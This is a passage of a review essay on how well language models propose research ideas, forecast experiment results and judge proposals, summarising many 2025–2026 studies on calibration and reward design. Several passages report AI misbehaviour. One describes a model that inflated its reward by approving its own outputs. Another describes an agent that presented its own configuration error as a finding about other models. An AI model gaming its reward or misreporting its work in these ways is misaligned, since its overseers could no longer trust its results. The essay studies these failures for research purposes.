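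Changing what a model reads has had a clearer effect on research ideas. For *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) generated 45,000 ideas on 15 machine learning topics, giving the models either no papers or sets of eight. In their main comparison, of four models from 2025, ideas based on the same eight papers were 6% to 18% less varied than ideas written without papers. When they pooled ideas from different sets, four of the five ways of choosing papers gave 10% to 18% more variety than using no papers. Average quality and novelty changed little.

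One reason is that a model relies heavily on a few of the papers it reads. Wang and colleagues removed papers one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's predictions for each part of an idea. In 79% of ideas, only one or two of the eight papers had the largest influence on any part. A team of agents with identical reading lists would therefore tend to build on the same few papers, so giving each agent a different list should help. But the advantage may be temporary. The 2026 versions of the models produced more varied ideas without any papers, and on average reading no longer added variety.

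### Spreading effort across candidates

A developer with a varied set of rough ideas must still decide which ones deserve more work. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Zhang (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, write 16 rough ideas on each of ten topics and then refine some of them into detailed proposals. The same model judged the proposals, and Zhang counted those that passed a quality threshold and did not duplicate another.

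Refining all 50 ideas in the final set produced an average of 21.8 strong, distinct proposals. Refining four randomly chosen ideas per topic, 40 in all, produced 22.2. Choosing the four to balance promise and variety produced 23.7, cut the duplicate rate from 24% to 17%, and used about 9% less computation than refining all 50. None of the unrefined ideas passed the threshold.

Choosing varied ideas therefore gained only about one and a half proposals over choosing at random. When four outside models rated a small sample of individual ideas, they gave slightly higher ratings to those from the method that refined every idea. This doesn't contradict the main result, since ratings of single ideas don't account for duplication. The larger problem is that Zhang never ran experiments to test the ideas. The judge gave higher scores for details such as datasets and points of comparison, which refinement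 adds whether or not the idea is good. The study gives some support to spreading effort over different ideas, but it can't show that this leads to better experiments.

### Learning from results

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of ideas automatically. Language models proposed ways to improve the training of other models, and an automated system wrote the code and ran it. In the first round, every idea was new. The second round was half new ideas and half variations on successful ones, and later rounds gradually included more variations.

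One task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. The standard method reached 48.0% accuracy, and after two rounds of search Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a method that reached 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. The other task was to train a small language model faster. The search cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although the human record was 2.1 minutes. Si and colleagues also had GPT-5 write the same number of ideas for this task without seeing any results, and the search found better ones. Ideas written by language models can therefore work well when experiments are quick and their results guide the next round.

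The same researchers then trained a model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas by rewarding it based on each idea's result. The average result improved, but the best did not. On the training-speed task, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end. Any idea whose code failed received zero reward. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complicated, so the model learned to favor simple ideas that were likely to run.

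Judging each idea by its own result favours safe ideas over long shots, as in the earlier example, even if the developer will keep only the best one. The training made the model's choices more cautious, and the researchers never asked it to estimate how likely its ideas were to work.

### The missing experiment on confidence

None of these experiments varied a model's confidence in its ideas. The 2024 study removed differences in wording before the reviews. Prompts that asked for originality changed the novelty of individual ideas and the measured variety of the set. Different reading lists changed variety but had little effect on novelty, and training on results reduced variety. In the 2025 study, the human reviewers expected too much of the model's ideas, and nobody asked the model for a forecast.

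The results still count against the claim that models need more confidence to propose ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, but most were repeats and the good ones were hard to identify. More confidence would not obviously help with either problem. But confidence could matter later, if a model that doubts an idea tests it carelessly or gives up after one failure.

To test directly whether confidence produces better ideas, a developer could give one model two sets of instructions. The developer would tell the model in one set that each of its ideas is likely to succeed, and in the other that most will fail but a single success is enough. Both sets would ask for equally varied ideas. One separate agent would then run the same number of ideas from each set, and the developer would compare the best results on a held-out test. The agent would have to work from neutrally worded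 proposals, because confident wording might affect how hard it tries.

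## Tests of how well models predict research results

A developer who has 100 ideas but can run only 20 experiments needs to know which ideas are likely to work. In 2025 and 2026, several groups asked language models to predict research results and compared the predictions with experiments or expert opinion. The findings seem to conflict. Some models ranked ideas well, while others did little better than guessing. Predictions were too optimistic on some tests and too pessimistic on others.

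### Forecasts for 288 machine-learning ideas

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested five models that were at or near the frontier in October 2026. The tasks were eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website for data science contests. They included identifying dog breeds in photographs and predicting taxi fares in New York. For each task, the researchers started with a working program that scored near the middle of the competition's leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to this program, then two further changes to each of the four new programs. This made 12 ideas per model for each task, or 288 in all. Each model wrote the code for its own ideas, and each idea had one run of at most 15 minutes.

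Bansal and colleagues asked for ideas that would raise the score in half of the prompts and ideas that would lower it in the other half, so that there would be plenty of failures to predict. Even the harmful ideas had to look like something a competent researcher might suggest. The three models that proposed the ideas, and also Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3, then predicted the new score for every idea. They saw the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the new code. Dropping failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 ideas to analyse.

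The eight tasks are scored differently, so the researchers measured each change in standard deviations (σ) of the changes on that task. An improvement of +1σ is about as large as the typical spread of results on the task.

| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction | Top-ranked idea's gain as a share of the best idea's | Average actual change per 1σ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 70% | 0.80σ |
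| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 64% | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 62% | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 42% | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 36% | 0.62σ |

R² measures how closely the predictions follow the results. It is 1 if the points on a graph of predicted against actual changes lie on a straight line, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. The slope of the line that best fits the graph is how much the average prediction rises for each extra 1σ of actual change.

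Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of the change in score for 82% of the ideas. About 43% of all the ideas raised the score, so a model that always predicted a fall would have been right at most 57% of the time. Every model did better once Bansal and colleagues left out changes smaller than 0.25σ, which can go either way by chance.

Some models were much better than others at proposing helpful changes. Among the changes meant to raise the score, 88% of Fable 5.1's succeeded, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. This does not show that GPT-6 Astra was overconfident, because the prompt asked for at least one ambitious idea each time and did not ask how likely each idea was to work. The models also had to propose changes that they expected to lower the score, and these are better evidence of misjudgement. Kimi K3's raised the score 27% of the time, and the other two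 models' did so 15% of the time. For example, GPT-6 Astra proposed making a penalty on large weights ten times stronger in the dog-breed program. The score rose by 1.00σ, although Opus 5.5 had predicted a fall of 1.29σ.

### What the forecasts are worth when choosing ideas

Bansal and colleagues treat R² as their main measure because, under a simple assumption, it determines how good the chosen idea will be. The assumption is that predictions and results both follow bell-shaped normal distributions. The argument then has three steps:

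1. Among n ideas, the best one beats the average idea by m standard deviations, where m depends only on n. It averages about 1.5 for 10 ideas and 2.5 for 100.
2. By the same reasoning, the highest prediction is m standard deviations above the average prediction.
3. The correlation between predictions and results is √R². An idea whose prediction is m standard deviations above average will therefore have a result that is, on average, √R² × m standard deviations above average.

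Dividing the gain of the top-ranked idea by the gain of the best idea gives

(√R² × m) / m = √R².

For Opus 5.5, this is √0.49, or 70%. With 100 ideas, the best one would be about 2.5σ better than the average idea. Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would be about 1.8σ better than average, and Kimi K3's only 0.9σ better. If most ideas do harm, though, even an idea well above average may improve little on the existing program.

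The forecasts are more useful for drawing up a shortlist. Under the same assumption, the 20 ideas that Opus 5.5 ranked highest out of 100 would include the best one almost 90% of the time, compared with about half the time for Kimi K3's top 20 and 20% of the time for a random 20. A developer who can run 20 experiments would therefore lose little by testing only Opus 5.5's top 20 and using the results to pick the best.

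This calculation may not apply to long shots. If one idea in 100 is worth more than all the others together, the results do not follow a normal distribution, and a good correlation across ordinary ideas is weak evidence that a model would spot the exception. Including harmful ideas on purpose may also have made the models look better, since ideas that differ widely are easier to rank. A list of only serious attempts to improve a program would probably have a narrower range.

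The forecasts were also much better on some tasks than on others. Opus 5.5's forecasts had an R² of 0.94 for classifying abusive comments and 0.39 for classifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. By the same formula, its top-ranked idea would capture 90% of the best idea's gain on the first task and 14% on the second. These figures are rough because each task had only about 34 ideas, but a developer can't assume that a model's record on one problem applies to the next. More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest.

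A model can also predict a score accurately without predicting progress. One task was to predict whether people who asked strangers online for a free pizza would get one. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that records whether the giver's username is known, which raised the score by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had a close prediction of 2.96σ. But only successful requests have a giver, so the column largely reveals the answer. In alignment research, a model could be just as good at predicting which methods will raise the score on a flawed safety test.

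### Calibration and the slope

Every slope in the table is below 1. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2σ. All five models underestimate large changes, as Bansal and colleagues conclude, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would too.

Suppose two coins decide how each idea turns out, each adding a point for heads and subtracting one for tails. A forecaster can see only one of them. The hidden coin averages zero, so the best prediction is the visible coin's value, +1 or −1. Ideas with a prediction of +1 gain 2 points half of the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 1, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But it predicted only +1 for every idea that gained 2 points, underestimating all of the biggest successes by half. The slope of its predictions against the results is only 0.5.

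Its R² is also 0.5, because a calibrated forecaster's slope equals its R². Opus 5.5 has a slope of 0.61 and an R² of 0.49, so its predictions were larger than its accuracy justified. The last column of the table is R² divided by the slope, which gives the average actual change when a model predicted a change of 1σ. It was about 0.8σ for Opus 5.5 and between 0.6σ and 0.7σ for the other models. The models therefore underestimated the ideas that turned out best but overestimated the ones with the highest predictions.

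A developer choosing what to test has only the predictions, so overestimation is the error to correct. Of 100 ideas, the one that Opus 5.5 ranked highest would have a predicted gain of about 2.2σ over the average idea and an actual gain of about 1.8σ. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, and it arises before any experiment has taken place. Multiplying every prediction by 0.8 would correct the overestimate on average. It would not change the ranking, the R² or the chosen idea, because it affects calibration but not discrimination. However, the factor of 0.8 was estimated from gains and losses together on eight small tasks, and a developer would have to estimate it again for other kinds of research.

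### Do models favour their own ideas?

A model that overrated its own ideas could not safely both propose and evaluate them. To test for this, Bansal and colleagues measured how far each prediction lay above the line that best fitted that model's predictions, and compared this distance with the other four models' distances for the same idea. On average, models rated their own ideas 0.01σ higher than the other models did (95% confidence interval −0.06σ to 0.08σ), so any preference for their own ideas was small.

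This test could have missed some kinds of self-preference. All the ideas in the study came from language models, so it could not detect a general preference for model-written work over human work. The predictors also saw each idea in a fresh prompt, with no indication of who wrote it, and had no earlier work to defend. An agent that has spent hours on a project may judge it differently. The method also removes each model's general optimism before the comparison. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, reviewing agents overestimated patches from every model, and a test for self-preference alone would have missed most of that overestimation.

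An agent can also misjudge its work by misunderstanding what happened. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) covers an earlier round of these tests. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An evaluator needs to catch such faults, and asking it to predict scores does not test that ability.

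### Choosing between research ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The models had to predict which method did better on most of the tests in the paper. Each of the 1,585 pairs used for testing included at least one idea published after the models' training data ended.

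GPT-4.1 chose the better idea in 51.9% of pairs, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well. After Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs, it reached 77%. The models without this training may have been slightly better at the task than their scores suggest, because Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. Random guessing on each question would have scored 25%.

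Human experts found the task hard too. Wen and colleagues asked 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs in their own areas, with five researchers per pair. The majority view was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the trained model was right on 64.4%. The difference is only seven pairs, but it suggests that experts' first impressions are easy to beat. On 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas from the study by Si and colleagues, the trained model was right 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

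In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments, predicted how each would turn out and chose one. The researchers compared the predictions with the outcomes of all five. They found no evidence that the experiment an agent chose was better than the one it wrote first. This doesn't necessarily mean the agents chose at random, because they may have written their best idea first. If they did, having them write four more and choose among the five added no measurable benefit.

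### Judging safety research proposals

Much of AI safety research has no score to predict, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models agree with experienced safety researchers about which proposals are better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

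At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another researcher shared that preference only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% among judgements that the researchers made with strong confidence after a discussion. In 17% of the disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality.

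Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and the worst agreed with 41%. The margins of error are about 10 percentage points, so almost none of these scores clearly differs from guessing. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have got most of the other 18 wrong, where both proposals answered the same question. In those pairs, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to.

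A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and apparently could not search the web. Fable 5 did score higher with more reasoning effort, and it scored only 48% at its lowest reasoning setting.

The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers rather than the success of the proposals, since nobody carried them out. In the 2025 study by Si and colleagues, expert scores for untested ideas had almost no relationship to the results. A model that matched the researchers perfectly could replace their advice on what to fund, but it would also repeat their mistakes. Disagreement could mean that the model was wrong or that it had detected something the researchers missed.

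The wording of a prompt can also greatly change a model's judgements. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), LLaMA-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, judged whether research proposals were sound. With a standard prompt, it accepted every proposal that experts considered sound, but also about 95% of those they considered unsound. With a stricter prompt, it rejected 56% of the unsound proposals, but also 26% of the sound ones. The standard prompt might suit a bold search in which tests are cheap enough to try many unsound ideas, while the stricter prompt would be better before an expensive experiment.

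### Experiments in physics, chemistry and biology

The most discouraging results come from the natural sciences. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (April 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions about experiments published after March 2025. The models received a description of each experiment's set-up and measurements and predicted the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a written explanation. The strongest models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025 and are about a year older than those Bansal and colleagues tested.

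The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. The models' inability to tell which of their answers were right is more worrying than their average accuracy. They were right about 20% of the time whether they stated high or low confidence, and whether or not they thought the outcome was predictable without running the experiment. Experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they thought were unpredictable to about 80% on those they thought were highly predictable.

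This makes the experts far more useful than the models, even though their average accuracy is no better. If the experts had used only those two extreme ratings, an average accuracy of 20% would mean they rated about a fifth of the questions as highly predictable. A laboratory could then rely on their predictions for that fifth, with an error rate of 20%, and spend its budget on the rest. With the models, it could not tell which experiments to skip. Lowering the models' confidence would not solve this, because it would not help separate their correct predictions from their wrong ones.

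Background facts selected by experts raised the models' accuracy by only about three percentage points on average, and background that the models wrote themselves often lowered it.

The difference between these results and those of Bansal and colleagues may come from easier questions, rather than from models learning to predict experiments within a year. The newer models could see a working program, its current score and the exact change. They also got credit for roughly correct predictions, because R² is higher when forecasts are closer to the results, while an answer in *SciPredict* had to match the outcome or fall within an accepted range. Separating progress from easier questions would require testing the same models on both sets of questions.

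### Why some tests find overestimates and others underestimates

Difficulty explains part of the disagreement. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on science trivia, reading comprehension, logic puzzles and other questions. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. On average, the models gave their answers an 88% chance of being right, and 79% were. But they were overconfident on the hardest question sets and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people, called the hard-easy effect, since the 1970s.

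To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probabilities came from US life tables. The models' confidence rose with their chances of being right, but by much less than it should have. For a margin of one year, they gave an average probability of 34.2% when the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they gave 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

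The low slopes in the study by Bansal and colleagues could come from sorting predictions by outcome, but this pattern can't. The researchers here sorted the questions by difficulty, which was visible to the models, and a calibrated model would have stated about 10% for the hardest ones.

If the same pattern holds for research ideas, models will be most overconfident about long shots. In the earlier example, an agent with ten trials should test an idea with a 10% chance of working, but not one with a 2% chance. A model that gave both about a 34% chance would recommend testing both. An agent that pursues long shots therefore needs especially good calibration at low probabilities, which few tests have measured.

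Most of the 11 models are old, though, and the better ones did well. The five reasoning models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave an average confidence of 53.5% on the life-expectancy questions when the true figure was 54.2%. The other six gave 66.5% when the true figure was 52.8%, and the hard-easy effect was more than four times as strong in those six. Newer models may show an even weaker effect, but life tables are a much more familiar subject than untested research ideas.

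The studies also measured different quantities. Michael and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues asked models for the probability that an answer or a patch was right, and found that the models' probabilities were too high on average. Bansal and colleagues asked for the size of a change. Those predictions can be too small for the largest successes and still too large for the ideas a developer would choose. Wen and colleagues and Baig and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two proposals, which tests only discrimination, the ability to tell better proposals from worse ones. A model could do that well and still expect both proposals to succeed when neither will.

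## Training one model for two standards

A developer can try to get bold proposals and honest probabilities from the same model by rewarding it differently in each role. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores many of the model's attempts at a task, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

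### Two rewards for one idea

A proposer that submits k ideas can receive the score of the best one:

proposer's reward = max(r₁, r₂, …, r_k),

where r₁ is the result of the first idea, r₂ of the second, and so on. An evaluator that gives an idea the probability q can receive the Brier score with a minus sign:

evaluator's reward = −(q − x)²,

where x is 1 if the idea works and 0 if it fails.

In the earlier example, safe ideas are worth 5 and long shots have a 10% chance of being worth 30. If the proposer has already submitted one safe idea, a second would leave the best result at 5 and earn nothing extra. A long shot would raise the best result by 25 if it worked, or by 2.5 on average, so the proposer should submit the long shot. A reward for the average result would favour the second safe idea.

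The evaluator does best by giving the long shot a 10% chance, for an expected penalty of 0.09. Saying 60% would raise the expected penalty to 0.34. The idea works one time in ten, and then the proposer gains 25 and the evaluator loses 0.81. An evaluator that raised its estimates to avoid such losses would lose more overall. The two rewards don't conflict as long as one applies only to the proposals and the other only to the estimates.

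### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Most experiments with best-of-k rewards use questions with a right answer. If a model has a chance p of solving a question in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 5% chance per attempt becomes 64% over 20 attempts.

In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) grouped a model's attempts and gave each attempt the score of the best one in its group. The table shows results on a set of logic and number puzzles for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The first figure in each cell is the success rate for one attempt, and the second is the rate of at least one success in k attempts.

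| Training | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% / 10.1% | 10.9% / 21.6% |
| Each attempt scored separately | 12.9% / 21.3% | 45.2% / 56.0% |
| Best of k | 17.9% / 29.8% | 44.5% / 57.4% |
| Best of k, then each attempt separately | 30.8% / 40.6% | 46.8% / 57.9% |

The best-of-k reward helped the smaller model a lot and the larger one very little. The smaller model's success rate on cryptographic puzzles was 1% after ordinary training and 97% after the two-stage training, but on sequence puzzles it rose only from 10% to 11%. On maze puzzles, the best-of-k reward made the model's wrong answers more varied, while ordinary training did not. Rewarding wrong answers at random made the model worse, so the benefit did not come simply from tolerating mistakes.

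A best-of-k reward can also make single attempts worse. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model with a reward for the best of eight attempts. Averaged over five training runs, its success rate rose from 83.8% to 85.5% with eight attempts but fell from 70.1% to 67.7% with one.

The cause is that the reward weights questions unequally. On any one question, it changes the model in the same direction as an ordinary reward would, but the size of the change is multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where k is the number of attempts and p is the model's chance of solving the question on a single attempt. With eight attempts, the multiplier is about 5.6 for a question the model solves 5% of the time, and less than a millionth for one it solves 90% of the time. The model therefore learns almost entirely from hard questions. Because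 the same weights handle all the questions, changes that help with hard ones can make its answers to easy ones worse.

Research ideas usually get a graded score instead of a right or wrong, so under a best-of-k reward an idea earns extra credit only by beating the others in its group. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a more stable way to train on such scores. A best-of-k reward fits the problem that Si and colleagues had, where rewarding each idea's own result improved the average idea but not the best. They tried penalising similar ideas and showing the model its earlier attempts, but saw no clear early gains from either. When each idea is rewarded for its own result, 128 copies of one reliable idea earn as much per idea as a single copy, whereas under a best-of-k reward the extra copies add nothing. However, training can reinforce a long shot only after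 the model has proposed it and the experiment has worked, so a best-of-k reward could still be slow to find rare successes.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

An ordinary reward for right answers gives a model no reason to admit doubt, since a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer. If the answer's true chance of being right is p and the model reports q, the expected reward is

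p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The model does best by reporting q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, however, the expected reward would be −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and zero for an answer with no chance of being right, so the model could gain by being wrong on purpose.

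Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs. With the ordinary reward, the model answered 63.0% correctly, and its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, was 0.37. A model with that accuracy would have the same calibration error if it claimed certainty every time. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1% and calibration error was 0.03. Discrimination rose from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.69. On mathematics, accuracy was almost unchanged at 72.7%, and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

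The combined reward would be a bad choice for training a model to propose ideas. A calibrated model would earn an average of 0.81 for a safe idea with a 90% chance of working and only 0.01 for a long shot with a 10% chance. That ratio is 81 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 when only success is rewarded. A developer who used the combined reward to make a research assistant honest about its own proposals would also push it toward safer ones.

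Later work has found that calibration training can reduce discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that three standard methods all cut calibration error, from 24–26% to 8–14%, but lowered discrimination from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models kept stating a few high confidence values, so training had little variety to work with. Training the models on examples first roughly doubled the number of different values they stated and kept discrimination higher. For choosing experiments, the loss of discrimination could matter more than the gain in calibration.

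*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration of large language models* (2026) reports that badly designed rewards reduce accuracy mainly on harder questions, and that some otherwise acceptable rewards bias a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds a reward for confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer. *CALIBER* (2026) also trains the confidence a model states before it starts reasoning, which is closer to forecasting an experiment's result before running it. Unless the model is first trained separately on that forecast, its estimates take only a few values.

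### Both rewards in one model

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) came closest to training one model for both standards. They trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers to each question and a confidence for each. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty, so the model could earn credit for an unlikely answer while giving it a low probability.

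In medical diagnosis, where several answers could be right, this worked well. The model scored 0.77 for how many correct diagnoses it found, against 0.65 for a model trained to give one answer and sampled three times. Its top answer had a calibration error of only 0.01 but was right less often, 43% of the time instead of 55%.

On hard questions with a single right answer, the calibration error for the top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, even though the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. In cases that call for boldness, a research assistant with the same habit might list three long shots at 40%, 30% and 30% when each had a 5% chance, wrongly implying that one of them was certain to work.

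### Training a judge of research ideas

These models answered questions with known answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to pick which of two research methods did better on the same benchmark. They collected 11,488 such pairs and used most of them for training. The model's accuracy on the test pairs rose from 20.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 reached 61.1% without this training.

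The starting figure is below chance because of the scoring. As in the study by Wen and colleagues, the model had to choose the better method in both orders, so chance was 25%. A model that always picked the method listed first would score zero. If the order decided the answer in 60 of 100 pairs and the model guessed consistently in the other 40, it would score about 20%.

Learning to ignore the order could therefore have raised the score to 50% without any knowledge of research. The trained models chose consistently in more than 85% of pairs, so up to 30 of the 57 points gained may have come from consistency. The remaining 27 points show an improvement in discrimination.

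That skill carried over only partly to new material. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, the same model scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5, and the best of the trained versions scored 49.1%. On the pairs that Wen and colleagues assembled for their own study, the scores were 63.4% and 67.5%. Leaderboards list methods that somebody finished and reported, so the training pairs probably included few of the outright failures that a bold proposer would produce. The model only named a winner, so the training did not teach it how likely either method was to work.

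Mule and colleagues also trained versions to explain their choices. One stopped giving reasons but was still rewarded, and when they penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Another called an idea better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Developers should check such an evaluator against results rather than rely on how convincing its explanations are.

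Where results are slow or expensive, a developer might train the evaluator on expert ratings instead. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tested this with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher rated six AI-written ideas and one human-written idea on a scale from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues tuned a model-based evaluator to these ratings and used it to choose six ideas for a second round, typically about three weeks later. In that round, the researchers also rated the human-written idea again, without having been told it would return.

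The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, but the human idea, which had not changed, scored 0.44 points higher. After subtracting the change in each researcher's score for the human idea, the AI ideas' scores had fallen by 0.16 points (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45), so the results don't show that the tuning improved the AI ideas.

The study doesn't rule out that the tuning helped. The rise in the human idea's rating could be due to chance, and nearly half of the AI ideas appeared in both rounds, which would hide part of any improvement. Without the repeated ideas, the corrected gain is 0.12 points, which is also well within chance.

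A general rise in ratings would make an evaluator less calibrated but would not change how it ranks ideas. But individual researchers' ratings of the same idea also moved up and down by different amounts, and this noise makes the ranking less reliable too. A developer can detect both problems with little extra work by including a few old ideas in every new round of ratings.

### Does boldness spread between roles?

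If the proposer and evaluator share one set of weights, every change to the proposer also changes the evaluator. Training a model to submit long shots might therefore make it overrate them. No published experiment appears to have tested this by rewarding a model for the best of several research ideas and then measuring its calibration on ideas from other sources. Several similar experiments have had mixed results.

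Overconfidence can spread from one subject to another. The model that Damani and colleagues used had an average calibration error of 0.40 before reinforcement learning, measured on six sets of questions unlike the training questions. Training with the ordinary reward raised the error to 0.46, while training with the combined reward lowered it to 0.21. But the ordinary reward encouraged the model to give its most likely answer, which is the opposite of being bold.

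Puri and colleagues also trained models without a calibration reward, which gives a better test of boldness. On medical diagnosis, the calibration error for the top answer was 0.16 in the model trained to give three answers and 0.34 in the model trained to give one. On the hard single-answer questions, the errors were 0.38 and 0.48, and on programming tasks they were about equal. Rewarding variety did not make these models more overconfident than ordinary training did. Part of the difference may come from the format, since listing three possibilities could itself make a model less sure of the first.

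Skill at one role doesn't reliably carry over to the other either. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to solve mathematics problems, then had them judge another model's solutions. Their accuracy as judges changed by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 percentage points. Training the models only to judge solutions instead raised that accuracy by 5 to 17 points, and the resulting models solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. If the same holds for research ideas, a developer would do better to train the evaluator's role first.

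The clearest damage occurred when a model's own verdicts decided its reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) had one model follow complicated instructions and judge whether it had done so. The model could raise its reward by writing better answers or by judging more leniently. After 400 training steps, its true accuracy had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, which Dash and colleagues attribute to the judge approving almost everything. They reduced the problem by continuing to train the judge on examples with known verdicts and penalising it for indiscriminate approval.

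Boldness did not cause this failure. A best-of-k reward based on measured results would not cause it either, because the proposer would gain nothing by raising a stated probability. But such a reward would not discourage inflated probabilities, so the evaluator's calibration could still drift as a side effect, as results on the easy questions did in the experiment by Barakat and colleagues.

A direct test would train several copies of one model to propose research ideas, rewarding some for the average result of their ideas and others for the best result out of k. All the copies would then estimate the probability of success for the same few hundred ideas, written by other models or people, whose results the experimenters already had. If boldness spreads from proposals to estimates, the best-of-k copies should give higher probabilities, especially to ideas that rarely work. The copies need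 a common list because the best-of-k copies would propose harder ideas, and models tend to be more overconfident about harder questions. A third group, trained to make its proposals sound promising, would show whether overselling spreads when boldness does not. The experimenters would need to repeat each kind of training several times, because two runs with the same reward can produce different models.

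Repeating the test with calibration training added, either in the same weights or in a separate copy, would show whether that training is enough to stop any spread. Si and colleagues' automated system, which can run hundreds of ideas at a time, would make this experiment practical.

### Separate prompts, shared weights or a separate evaluator

Until someone runs that test, the best comparison of the three arrangements comes from the question-answering experiments by Damani and colleagues. Their separate evaluator was a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

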